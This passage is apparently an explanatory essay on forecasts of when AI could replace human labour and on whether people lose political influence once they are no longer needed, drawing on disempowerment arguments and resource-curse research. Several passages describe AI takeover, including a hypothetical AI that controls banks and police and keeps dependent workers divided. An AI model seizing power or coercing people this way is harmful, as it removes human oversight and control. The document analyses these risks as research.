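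Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a gap of several decades only if researchers thought a long disruption very likely, so the order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before answering, those asked about occupations gave dates for particular jobs, which may have reminded them of everything a surgeon or a shop assistant does in a day.

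Whatever the cause, researchers evidently don't have a settled date in mind for full automation, and the earlier date is no better evidence of their real view than the later one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely than the later one, for occupations, and combines the two questions into one estimate.

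A small change in how much machines must do can also move the forecast date by decades. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could do. The median respondent expected an even chance of 90% within 25 years and of 99% within 50. That leaves another 25 years for the step from 90% to 99%, which fits Lee's expectation that the last 1% of many jobs will be the hardest to automate.

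According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts published its newest figures in September 2026 but ran the survey in December 2024, before most of the agents in Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures existed. About 10% of the researchers it invited replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The survey probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. That could bias the forecast dates, since *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies.

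### A panel on non-physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, defined as a commercial AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. A system could qualify if it cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

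The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% removes the assumption and gives rough chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the even-odds date in the late 2050s.

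An AI could meet this definition and still replace very few workers. The definition excludes physical jobs, such as a power station fitter's. It could also be met by a system that did an accountant's work at five times the cost, which no company trying to save money would use. The forecast also concerns when the panel will agree that such an AI exists, which may be some time after it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute once misreported the answers to a similar question. According to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, it first presented 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say rapid progress had come closest to what happened. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because experts who were all certain of the prediction would also be certain that most of the panel would say something else.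 The institute corrected the wording after a reader objected.

### Capability, deployment and wording

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts capability and deployment separately. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the same chance on AI doing at least half of those jobs within ten years after that, and a 25% chance on it taking less than three. Adding the two medians gives 2044, but if the delays were independent and each might be very long, the combined date would be later, by Greenblatt's point about medians.

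| Forecast | Includes physical work? | Must AI already be in use? | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, research parity | No | Yes, at the leading company | Early 2031 |
| Alexander, 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | No | 2034 |
| Cotra, self-sufficient AI | Yes | Yes | Before 2036 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | No | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, AGI | No | It must be on sale | 2050, if before 2100 |
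| Lee, self-sufficient AI | Yes | Yes | About 2076 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes | No | 2098 |

The forecast dates don't get later as the requirements get harder. Cotra expects machines to be running their whole supply chain before the experts expect AI to master office work, so they must disagree about capability as well as definitions. The two AI Impacts dates are the clearest example of a difference caused mainly by wording.

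Cotra told 80,000 Hours that on a panel she joined in New York, about seven of the ten speakers thought it more likely than not that by 2030 AI would do "everything humans can do". About eight of the ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she questioned some of them, they fell back on saying that AGI is a vague term. Evidently, their first answers were not forecasts that people would soon be unnecessary.

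Forecasters disagree more about deployment. Cotra thinks the AI industry would put capable machines to work within a couple of years. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told her in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases while working in real organisations, and that this limits how fast it can spread. Cotra may still be right about AI companies, which can experiment on themselves, but hospitals have more reason to wait.

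Cotra attributes much of the dispute to which period of history people rely on. Those who expect slow change point out that economic growth in rich countries stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change look back 10,000 years, over which growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year as more people produced more ideas and better ideas made it possible to feed more people. If AI and robots could make more AI and robots, they could restart that feedback loop without waiting for the population to grow. Those who expect slow change can also discount the opposing view because many past predictions of a revolution were false, while those who expect fast change can answer that many supposed bottlenecks turned out to cause only delays.

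### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee named similar things to watch for over the next two or three years. Cotra would predict a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated completely, and she would expect slower progress if automation didn't take over more of the supply chain. But stagnation in robotics would give her little evidence about microscopic machines, so that part of her forecast is harder to test early.

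Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If robots took over a growing share of work, he could imagine them doing all of it after a decade or so. Both forecasters would revise their dates based on how many robots there are and what they can do, so the dates should move closer together if either is badly wrong.

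Alexander thinks progress could be slower than he expects if AI can't learn continuously on the job, or if a shortage of computing power around 2028 does more harm than he assumes. Greenblatt thinks the main evidence against short timelines is that AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. A survey average can't be tested in the same way, because respondents may have had quite different reasons for their dates.

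### How earlier forecasts have held up

Forecasts of AI benchmark results have often been too low. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that by the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, which was more than the median forecaster had expected by the end of 2025. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimates that it is around 20 times as long.

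In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which AI is forecast to be able to do every task has also become earlier in each edition, by 19 years in total. If the researchers surveyed had used all the evidence available each time, some revisions should have made the date later, as happened with the occupation dates in 2022. Part of the change may come from who was asked, since the surveys from 2023 onwards recruited researchers from more conferences.

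*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, initially gave dates that were too early. In it, AI automated coding and then became superintelligent during 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that by the end of 2025 the organisation had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, although its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that its forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the scenario's writers judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had described.

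Nine months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, their forecasts changed direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists their November update, which forecasts in its title that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, will probably happen "in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. If AI took over that soon, it would still need people to keep the power on, unless Cotra's dates for production are years too late.

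None of this tests a forecast of self-sufficiency, because even Cotra's five-year forecast runs until 2031. The closest evidence about physical deployment is Lee's early optimism about delivery robots, but that is a single case, and nobody seems to have scored predictions about robots as carefully as predictions about benchmarks.

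## The argument that people have influence because they are needed

If AI stops needing human labour, people may lose both their jobs and one of the main reasons that governments and companies have for treating them well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture in this way, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies, officials and consumers would each replace people with something cheaper or better, and nobody would have to intend the overall result.

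### From dependence to influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that large institutions broadly give people what they want, although they often fail and nothing guarantees they will keep doing so. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. People also steer institutions unintentionally, because an economy, a state or a culture can't function unless enough people take part. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than the deliberate kind, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

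In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output is paid to workers. Most of the economy is therefore people making things for other people. A woman can buy coffee every morning because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. If AI did all the work, coffee growers would have no reason to supply her unless she had another source of money.

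Customs, stories and beliefs have also depended on people, because only people could pass them on. An ideology that ruined everyone who adopted it would eventually run out of followers, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to cultural works, an idea could keep spreading among those systems after it had stopped benefiting people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies adopt the same persona with a little prompting. Sydney is weak evidence that culture could continue without people, because it did little damage and people did most of the spreading.

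Institutions that depended less on people would have less reason to serve them. AI would help institutions that already profit from harming people, such as companies that sell addictive products, to do so more efficiently. People might lose influence only in relative terms, growing richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. The loss would be absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they couldn't afford food or heating.

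The claim that people are protected because others depend on their work is hard to test, since no society has run without human labour. Rich countries spend heavily on retired people who will never work again and on disabled people who never could, which counts against a strong version of the claim. But pensioners vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to receive pensions later. A group can evidently do well without working while the people around it still work, but it doesn't follow that a whole population could.

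### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Most governments get much of their money from taxing people's wages and spending, so they gain when people are educated, healthy and productive. The removal test can measure this dependence too. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which households pay $80 billion. If a tax revolt cuts household payments by a quarter, the government loses a fifth of its revenue. Years later, AI companies pay $380 billion and households pay $20 billion. The same revolt would cost the government $5 billion of its $400 billion revenue, or just over 1%. The government would have more money to spend on its citizens, but it would have much less to fear from them and a new reason to please the AI companies.

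Governments also depend on people to use force. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government can't treat its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because the soldiers and police could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else did. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it grew. People would probably still repair the weapons for some time, and they could refuse too. But a mechanic in a hangar doesn't face the crowd, and may never learn what the drone is for.

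Government officials apply rules and judge when to make exceptions. AI could handle far more cases, at any hour, and apply policy more consistently. If the government controlled it successfully, it also wouldn't take bribes or build a rival centre of power. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Anyone checking the AI's decisions might need another AI to understand them. Citizens could get quicker and fairer decisions from such a government while losing most of their say in what it decided. Officials' discretion has allowed favouritism as well as mercy, so replacing them would bring some gains as well as losses.

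Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one system to spread to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to help people can also make them more dependent. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects households from the loss of wages, but they then rely on a state over which they no longer have economic leverage.

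The same connections can work in people's favour. Voters have used the state to restrain companies, and public opinion has changed both. Kulveit and colleagues accept that these connections are neutral. Their prediction that the harm will spread therefore also depends on the claim that companies, states and individuals will all have growing incentives to hand work to AI, so that no system stays strong enough to correct the others.

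### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They say powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or workers, and can affect who stays in power, by voting or revolting. Once AI can do the work, they argue, spending on schools, salaries or roads no longer earns a return, so states and companies will tend to stop paying for them. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists see in some countries that depend on oil or minerals.

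They think the effect of AI would be stronger than that of oil, because oil runs out and people have to manage the oil industry. They suggest watching where states get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the share that big oil producers get from oil, governments would be coming to depend on AI in the same way.

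This argument also applies to jobs that might survive because customers prefer a person. That preference supports human workers only if the people who have it also have money, or influence over someone who does. Parents may always want a human teacher for their children, but if they have no income and the state gains nothing from educated citizens, their preference won't keep the school open.

Kulveit and colleagues differ from Drago and Laine on who would end up with the power. In Drago and Laine's intelligence curse, governments and owners keep control, at least for a while, and neglect everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, even governments and owners could become figureheads, approving decisions they no longer understand.

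In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that culture and institutions have a lot of inertia and that incentives don't determine everything, but they argue that incentives win in the long run because states compete. They cite a model by MacInnes and colleagues in which only the forms of society that can compete with their rivals survive. In this model, a new technology lowers welfare if it makes some harsher form of society more competitive than the existing ones. Today, free and educated populations tend to make states strong, so governments have selfish reasons to allow freedom and education. Drago and Laine fear that labour-replacing AI would remove those reasons.

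### When refusing to work has any force

Both arguments assume that being needed gives people influence. It does so only if they can refuse to work as a group, if nobody can force them back, and if those who need their work can't replace them before the refusal starts to cause harm.

The timing can be written as a simple formula. Let *S* be the time that stocks last after the work stops, *R* the time it takes to find replacements, and *T* the time that the strikers can hold out. The disruption lasts for

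D = min(R, T) − S

or for no time at all if this is negative. The figures in the table are invented.

| Who refuses | Stocks last (*S*) | Replacements take (*R*) | Strikers hold out (*T*) | Disruption (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line crews | 1 week | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Chip-factory engineers | 52 weeks | 200 weeks | 20 weeks | None |
| Power-line crews, once robots can do the repairs | 1 week | 1 day | 10 weeks | None |

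Chip engineers are much harder to replace than line crews, but if they went on strike, existing AI systems could keep running on the chips they already had until the strikers' savings ran out. The engineers would have more leverage over a company that was trying to grow, because a shortage of new chips would affect it immediately. In AI's supply chain, the workers whose absence would matter soonest tend to have the most common skills, which weakens their bargaining position.

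Coercion shortens *T*. AI makes it cheaper for a government to monitor workers' messages and identify the organisers of a strike, which may allow it to end the strike in a day. The workers then have much less leverage, even though their labour is needed as much as before.

As automation advances, workers have a greater need to act together, because one worker leaving makes less difference. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse while production still needs people. People would then lose their influence as consumers while still having all their combined leverage as workers. A union that covered everybody could in principle win back their lost influence as consumers, though organising one would be very difficult.

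Later, the economy might still need human labour, but only from a small group of people, say 10,000 technicians, who do the work that machines can't. They could organise more easily than billions of people could, but they would also be easier to watch or buy off. Everyone else's influence would depend on whether the technicians were willing to strike on their behalf.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't require AI to be self-sufficient, because people could lose most of their influence while AI still depended on some of them. But the argument is weaker for the period before robots become good and cheap. Drago and Laine themselves expect that people might still earn money from manual work while AI is limited to tasks on computers.

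### Votes and whom the machines obey

People can also have influence without being useful, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter works. A democracy can tax whoever owns the machines and pay the proceeds to its citizens, and it can enforce the tax rather than rely on the owners' kindness.

Enforcing an election result still takes labour. If a president loses and refuses to leave office, the outcome depends on whether officials, judges and soldiers obey him. At present they are people who can refuse, so elections depend partly on the state's need for human labour. If machines did this work, those designed to follow the law would uphold the result even if the state needed nothing from the voters, but those that obeyed only the president would not. How states build and control their AI systems may therefore matter as much to voters as whether the state still needs their labour.

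Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue in form while the important decisions are made elsewhere, because politicians would rely on AI advice they couldn't check. That would be a loss, but elected politicians already rely on experts whose work they can't check, and they can dismiss a government department or ask a rival expert. The danger is greater if all the available advice comes from similar AI systems with the same faults.

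### Owning the machines

Ownership might protect people even better than votes. People now own virtually all the world's companies, land and machines, and the law doesn't let an AI system own anything. If AI did all the work, the profits would go to shareholders, who could also dismiss a company's managers if it served them badly. Humanity as a whole would live on income from its property, as a landlord does.

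Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, replies that Europe's landed aristocracy was in that position when the Industrial Revolution began. It owned most of the capital and controlled the government, but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and much of it went to newcomers who started small and reinvested their profits. Aristocrats couldn't have bought a share in every promising new business, just as nobody today can buy a share in every start-up.

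Millidge adds that owners can't capture all the value their property creates, because they don't know exactly what it is worth to its users. A landlord who understood farming could charge a tenant farmer nearly everything the land yielded, but he had no idea how much a factory on the same field would earn. If AI systems can keep what the owners fail to collect, they will build up capital of their own.

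Even small transfers of capital to AI systems add up. If 1% of the capital that people hold passes to AI systems in each round of investment, people hold 0.99^*n* of the total after *n* rounds, or about half after 69 rounds and 37% after 100. They could still be far richer than before. If the economy grew by 10% a round, it would be about 700 times its original size after 69 rounds, and people's half would be worth about 360 times what they started with. Millidge expects something like this, with most people living in great comfort while they lose control.

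People's share of capital falls towards zero only if no capital flows back to them from AIs. Suppose that in each round a government takes a share *b* of AI-held capital and gives it to people, while a share *a* of people's capital passes to AIs. People's share of the total then settles at *b*/(*a* + *b*). If both rates are 1%, people keep half, and if *b* is 3% instead, they keep three-quarters. Ownership would therefore protect people for as long as they could tax AI-held wealth, which depends on whether they control the state. Millidge thinks that political power may last longer than economic power, and that welfare states could keep distributing a large surplus.

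Readers of the LessWrong version of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Another answered that this excludes the many families who lost their titles and land. The first reader is right that owning property can keep a family comfortable, but Millidge's claim concerns the share of power that aristocrats held as a class, which did shrink.

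Another reader raised a more serious objection. If people had AI systems that were completely loyal to them and as capable as any others, they would be like aristocrats in 1800 who owned a given share of the capital and had the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Loyal AI could find the new industries, value them properly and manage them in the owners' interest. This would answer most of Millidge's points, including his argument that managers, who know far more about a company than its shareholders do, will hold the real power. But it assumes that loyal AI costs no more and performs no worse than other AI, which nobody has shown.

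Even if humanity kept all its capital, most people might not benefit. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better investment managers. Between 1980 and 2010, America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns, and the bigger the endowment, the higher the return. Somebody with no savings when wages collapse would have no capital to compound. Ownership would protect most people only if someone gave them a share.

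### People who fight back

Gradual disempowerment would take years, and people would notice at least some of it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that both accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse and omit the social processes that could slow or reverse the trend.

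One of these processes is interpretation. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if the bank was sound. Similarly, people who believe that AI is about to make them powerless may act on that belief long before it comes true. Some may organise against AI, much as English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers struck for limits on AI in 2023. Others, whose income depends on AI, may organise to defend it.

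Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese government has tighter control over companies, and the United States has left AI developers more freedom. Early choices about technology and law can then be hard to undo, as with the width of railway tracks. Psychologists have found that people often resist when they feel something is taking away their freedom. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, and might even prevent it.

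Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also argue that AI-equipped security forces could suppress a revolt. Competition also weakens the point about divergence, because a country that limited AI might fall behind one that didn't. But Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues give much more detail on why resistance would fail than on how it might succeed. If even one large region kept people in control and could defend itself, the outcome would not be the global and permanent loss they describe.

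But the critique doesn't show that resistance would work. The loom-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest broke out. Resistance might then come too late, because a strike works only while somebody needs the strikers. The Hollywood writers could bargain over AI because studios still depended on them. Resistance probably has a better chance early on, while the threat is still hard to see.

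### AI that rules the people it needs, and AI that serves people it doesn't

Two cases show that being needed and having influence can be entirely separate. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) provides useful terms for describing them. People suffer domination when AI systems have illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement when humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation.

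Ajeya Cotra noted that an AI could take over while it still depended on people for physical work. Suppose it controls the banks, the communications and the police, but needs people to repair the power lines. The crews are scattered, follow instructions through earpieces and know little about each other. If one worker refuses to work, the AI cuts off her pay and sends someone else. It has a reason to keep enough workers healthy, but not to let them decide anything. The workers are dominated and disenfranchised even though the AI would fail without them. Their position would improve only if they found out how much depended on them and stopped work together, so the AI would have a strong reason to keep them apart.

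In Nick Bostrom's automated Disneyland, AI runs everything for people without needing their work. People there are treated well even though they aren't needed, just as parents care for a newborn baby without expecting any work in return. People would keep their influence if the AI carried out their decisions, because they would still direct civilisation. If it looked after them according to its own judgement, they could be happy and healthy but have no say in how civilisation is run.

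Laine describes comfort of this kind in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of part of the essay series. His best case, as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Everyone there has a high standard of living, but someone without much capital has no chance of affecting the wider world.

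One of Millidge's readers questioned whether a peaceful loss of influence would be bad, since AI systems might deserve a share in the future as our children do. Another replied that by this reasoning people should welcome whoever takes over, and asked whether the new rulers would care about us.

Being needed protects people from rulers with bad goals, because even a selfish ruler has to keep a necessary workforce alive. If AI needed nobody, people's welfare would depend entirely on the goals of the AI or whoever controlled it. Bales mentions that AI systems that respected human flourishing might build safeguards to protect people from systems that didn't. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that giving each AI system good instructions isn't enough. An AI that faithfully serves a company will try to raise the company's profits, and one that faithfully serves a ministry will defend the ministry's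 budget. Both could do as their owners asked while the public lost out. Bostrom's scenario therefore requires AI systems that serve people in general, or institutions that ensure that serving an owner also benefits everyone else.

### Keeping people necessary on purpose

If being needed protects people, a society could try to keep AI dependent on them. Kulveit and colleagues discuss laws that would require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems can own, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Millidge proposes preventing the creation of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and fund themselves. He thinks that requiring a human in the loop would help, and that companies have little direct incentive to build such independent systems. Some of his readers disagreed about the incentive, arguing that an AI that can pursue a goal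 for years without supervision would be worth more to an employer, just as a person who can do so is.

The cost depends on how much work the rules reserve for people. In the extreme case that Korinek and Suh simulate, the economy eventually loses almost all its potential output. Even a moderate cost becomes large if competitors don't share it. If such rules held a country's growth to 5% a year while a neighbour with an economy of equal size grew by 10%, the country's economy would be only two-fifths as large as its neighbour's after 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be in the countries where people had the least influence. They also expect that the more value is lost to a rule, the harder companies will try to get round it, and conclude that limits on AI would mostly be stopgaps.

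A legal requirement also gives workers less leverage than a real shortage of their skills. Suppose the law requires a human operator to approve every important action at a power station that the AI could run alone. If the operators strike, the government can suspend the law and have the station running again that afternoon, so *R* in the formula for strikes is close to zero. The operators' influence lasts only while the government wants to keep the law, so it depends on the political influence that the law was supposed to protect. The law would still have some value, because an operator could refuse an illegal order and report it, and the government would have to suspend the law in public.

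People with a guaranteed role may also stop performing it properly. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that people lose the ability to govern if they don't practise, and that some important decisions should require slow human deliberation even when AI would decide more efficiently. Sahoo also proposes protected budgets for long-term public bodies. In Sahoo's simulation, ordinary safeguards delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35. Those numbers come from the assumptions in a simple model, so they don't predict real dates, but the concern about skills doesn't depend on them.

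Drago and Laine prefer to develop technology that makes people more productive, so that employers want to hire them without being required to by law. This avoids the inefficiency that such a law would impose, and it could work for as long as a person with AI achieves more than AI alone. In chess, that stopped being true once the human partner had nothing left to add. If the same happens in most other work, better tools will only have delayed people's loss of leverage.

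Competition would matter less if countries agreed on the same limits, or if one power dominated the rest. Drago and Laine doubt that AI-assisted coordination will arrive before AI starts replacing labour on a large scale, and they consider domination too dangerous because nobody could correct the dominant power if it became corrupt. An agreement would be easier to keep if it covered only a few decisions. Banks would press for the repeal of a rule that a person must approve every loan, because it would slow them down every day. Requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would be little burden in peacetime, but a government losing a war would have a strong reason to break the rule.

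## Historical evidence on need and political influence

If people have political influence because rulers need them, their influence should rise and fall with that need. Researchers have looked for a loss of influence in countries with oil, which lets a government fund itself without taxing many workers, and for a gain from the world wars, which forced governments to call on almost every family. Neither case is a clean experiment, because the countries that found oil or went to war were not chosen at random.

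### Governments that live on oil

An oil field brings in a lot of money and employs few people. A government that owns one can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to ask how it spends its money. It can also buy support with jobs and benefits, or hire more police. Political scientists call a state that relies on this kind of income a rentier state. Only the low taxes follow from needing people less, because a government that grew rich entirely from taxes could also afford more benefits and police.

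Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated how well its circumstances predicted its score five years later. In simplified form, his model is

D₅ = a + bX + cD₀ + controls

Here D₀ is the state's score at the start, D₅ is its score five years later, and X is its fuel exports as a percentage of national output. The controls include income per head, the Muslim share of the population and OECD membership. Ross estimated b at about −0.035. A state with fuel exports equal to 45% of its output, roughly the level in Nigeria and Kuwait, would therefore score about 1.5 points lower than a similar state with no fuel exports.

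The predicted loss was greater in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people, a new field that exported $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per head had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Exports of food and other farm products, which take many more workers and bring governments less money, did not have this effect. That fits the claim that being needed protects people. Ross did find an effect for metals and ores, but his later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), reports that petroleum is the only resource researchers have consistently linked to less democracy. Mines also employ few people relative to their revenue, so a small workforce may not be enough to weaken democracy unless the government also collects a great deal of money.

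Ross's direct test of taxation gives the claim only modest support. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic a year later. An extra 50 percentage points of revenue from these taxes was associated with about one extra point on his democracy scale. But including taxes in the model reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded when he looked two or three years ahead. In a separate test, including military spending reduced the effect of oil by about 6%, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The tax measure is also crude, because taxes on profits can include what oil companies pay.

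### Whether oil is to blame

Oil states may be undemocratic for reasons that predate the discovery of oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. Researchers can account for such lasting differences by comparing each country with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. When Ross did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy, as he acknowledged in a footnote.

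In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for a country to become less democratic as its resource income grew. They also examined 53 states that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy and resource income moved in opposite directions in 8 of them, moved together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26.

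Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that looking only at states with resources doesn't show what would have happened without those resources. Suppose an oil state's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while similar states without oil go from 20 to 50. The oil state has become more democratic, but it is now 20 points behind the others. Similarly, after the late 1970s, both groups became more democratic, but the states without oil moved faster and further.

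Andersen and Ross also argued that oil could not have had much effect on most governments before the 1970s, because foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. By one estimate, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person a year.

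| Analysis | Data | Democracy scale | Estimated effect of more oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | 113 states, 1971–1997 | 0–10 | −0.49 over five years |
| Haber and Menaldo | 163 countries, 1800–2006 | 0–100 | None, or slightly positive |
| Andersen and Ross, effect from 1980 | Haber and Menaldo's | 0–100 | −1.0 over five years |
| Andersen and Ross, effect from 1984 | Haber and Menaldo's | 0–100 | −4.7 over five years |

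The negative figures are for an increase of one standard deviation, which in Haber and Menaldo's data is $2,618 of oil per person a year. Even the largest is small compared with the gap between a dictatorship and a democracy. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3% of the variation in democracy scores among oil producers after 1984.

The timing is better evidence than the size of the effect. Oil in the ground seems to have mattered little until the money reached governments. But nationalisation made governments richer and less dependent on taxpayers at the same time, so the timing can't show which change mattered. Andersen and Ross also admit that they can't prove nationalisation was responsible. Many dictatorships without oil fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and oil may have mattered mainly by helping the dictators who had it survive that period.

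Later research has not settled the dispute. Ross cites a combined analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil reduces democracy, and notes that no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico has successfully become democratic since 1960. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that dictatorships in Latin America were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. David Waldner and Benjamin Smith raise a different problem in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020). If oil helped some small Arabian monarchies survive as separate states, a list of today's countries will contain more oil-rich monarchies than it otherwise would, even if oil never made any country less democratic.

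Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that researchers may be further from agreement on whether there is a political resource curse than they were a decade or more earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus, but find substantial evidence that oil wealth keeps authoritarian rulers in power. The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is much more mixed. Some studies in Ross's review find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no such benefit.

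Guyana is a recent test. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue. In 2020, the governing party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months before giving up power. For *Ballots over Barrels* (2026), Swenson and Schmoll interviewed 11 officials, politicians and experts and examined the country's political history. They blame the refusal on ethnic divisions, winner-take-all elections and parties with little commitment to democracy, all of which predate the discovery of oil. But large oil revenues began only recently, and a government might take decades to stop listening to people whose taxes it no longer needs.

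### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

Machines once greatly increased governments' need for ordinary men as soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways let governments move and supply much larger armies, while missiles and other precise long-range weapons later made such armies less useful. If being needed brings political influence, ordinary people should have gained influence while armies were growing and might have lost some afterwards.

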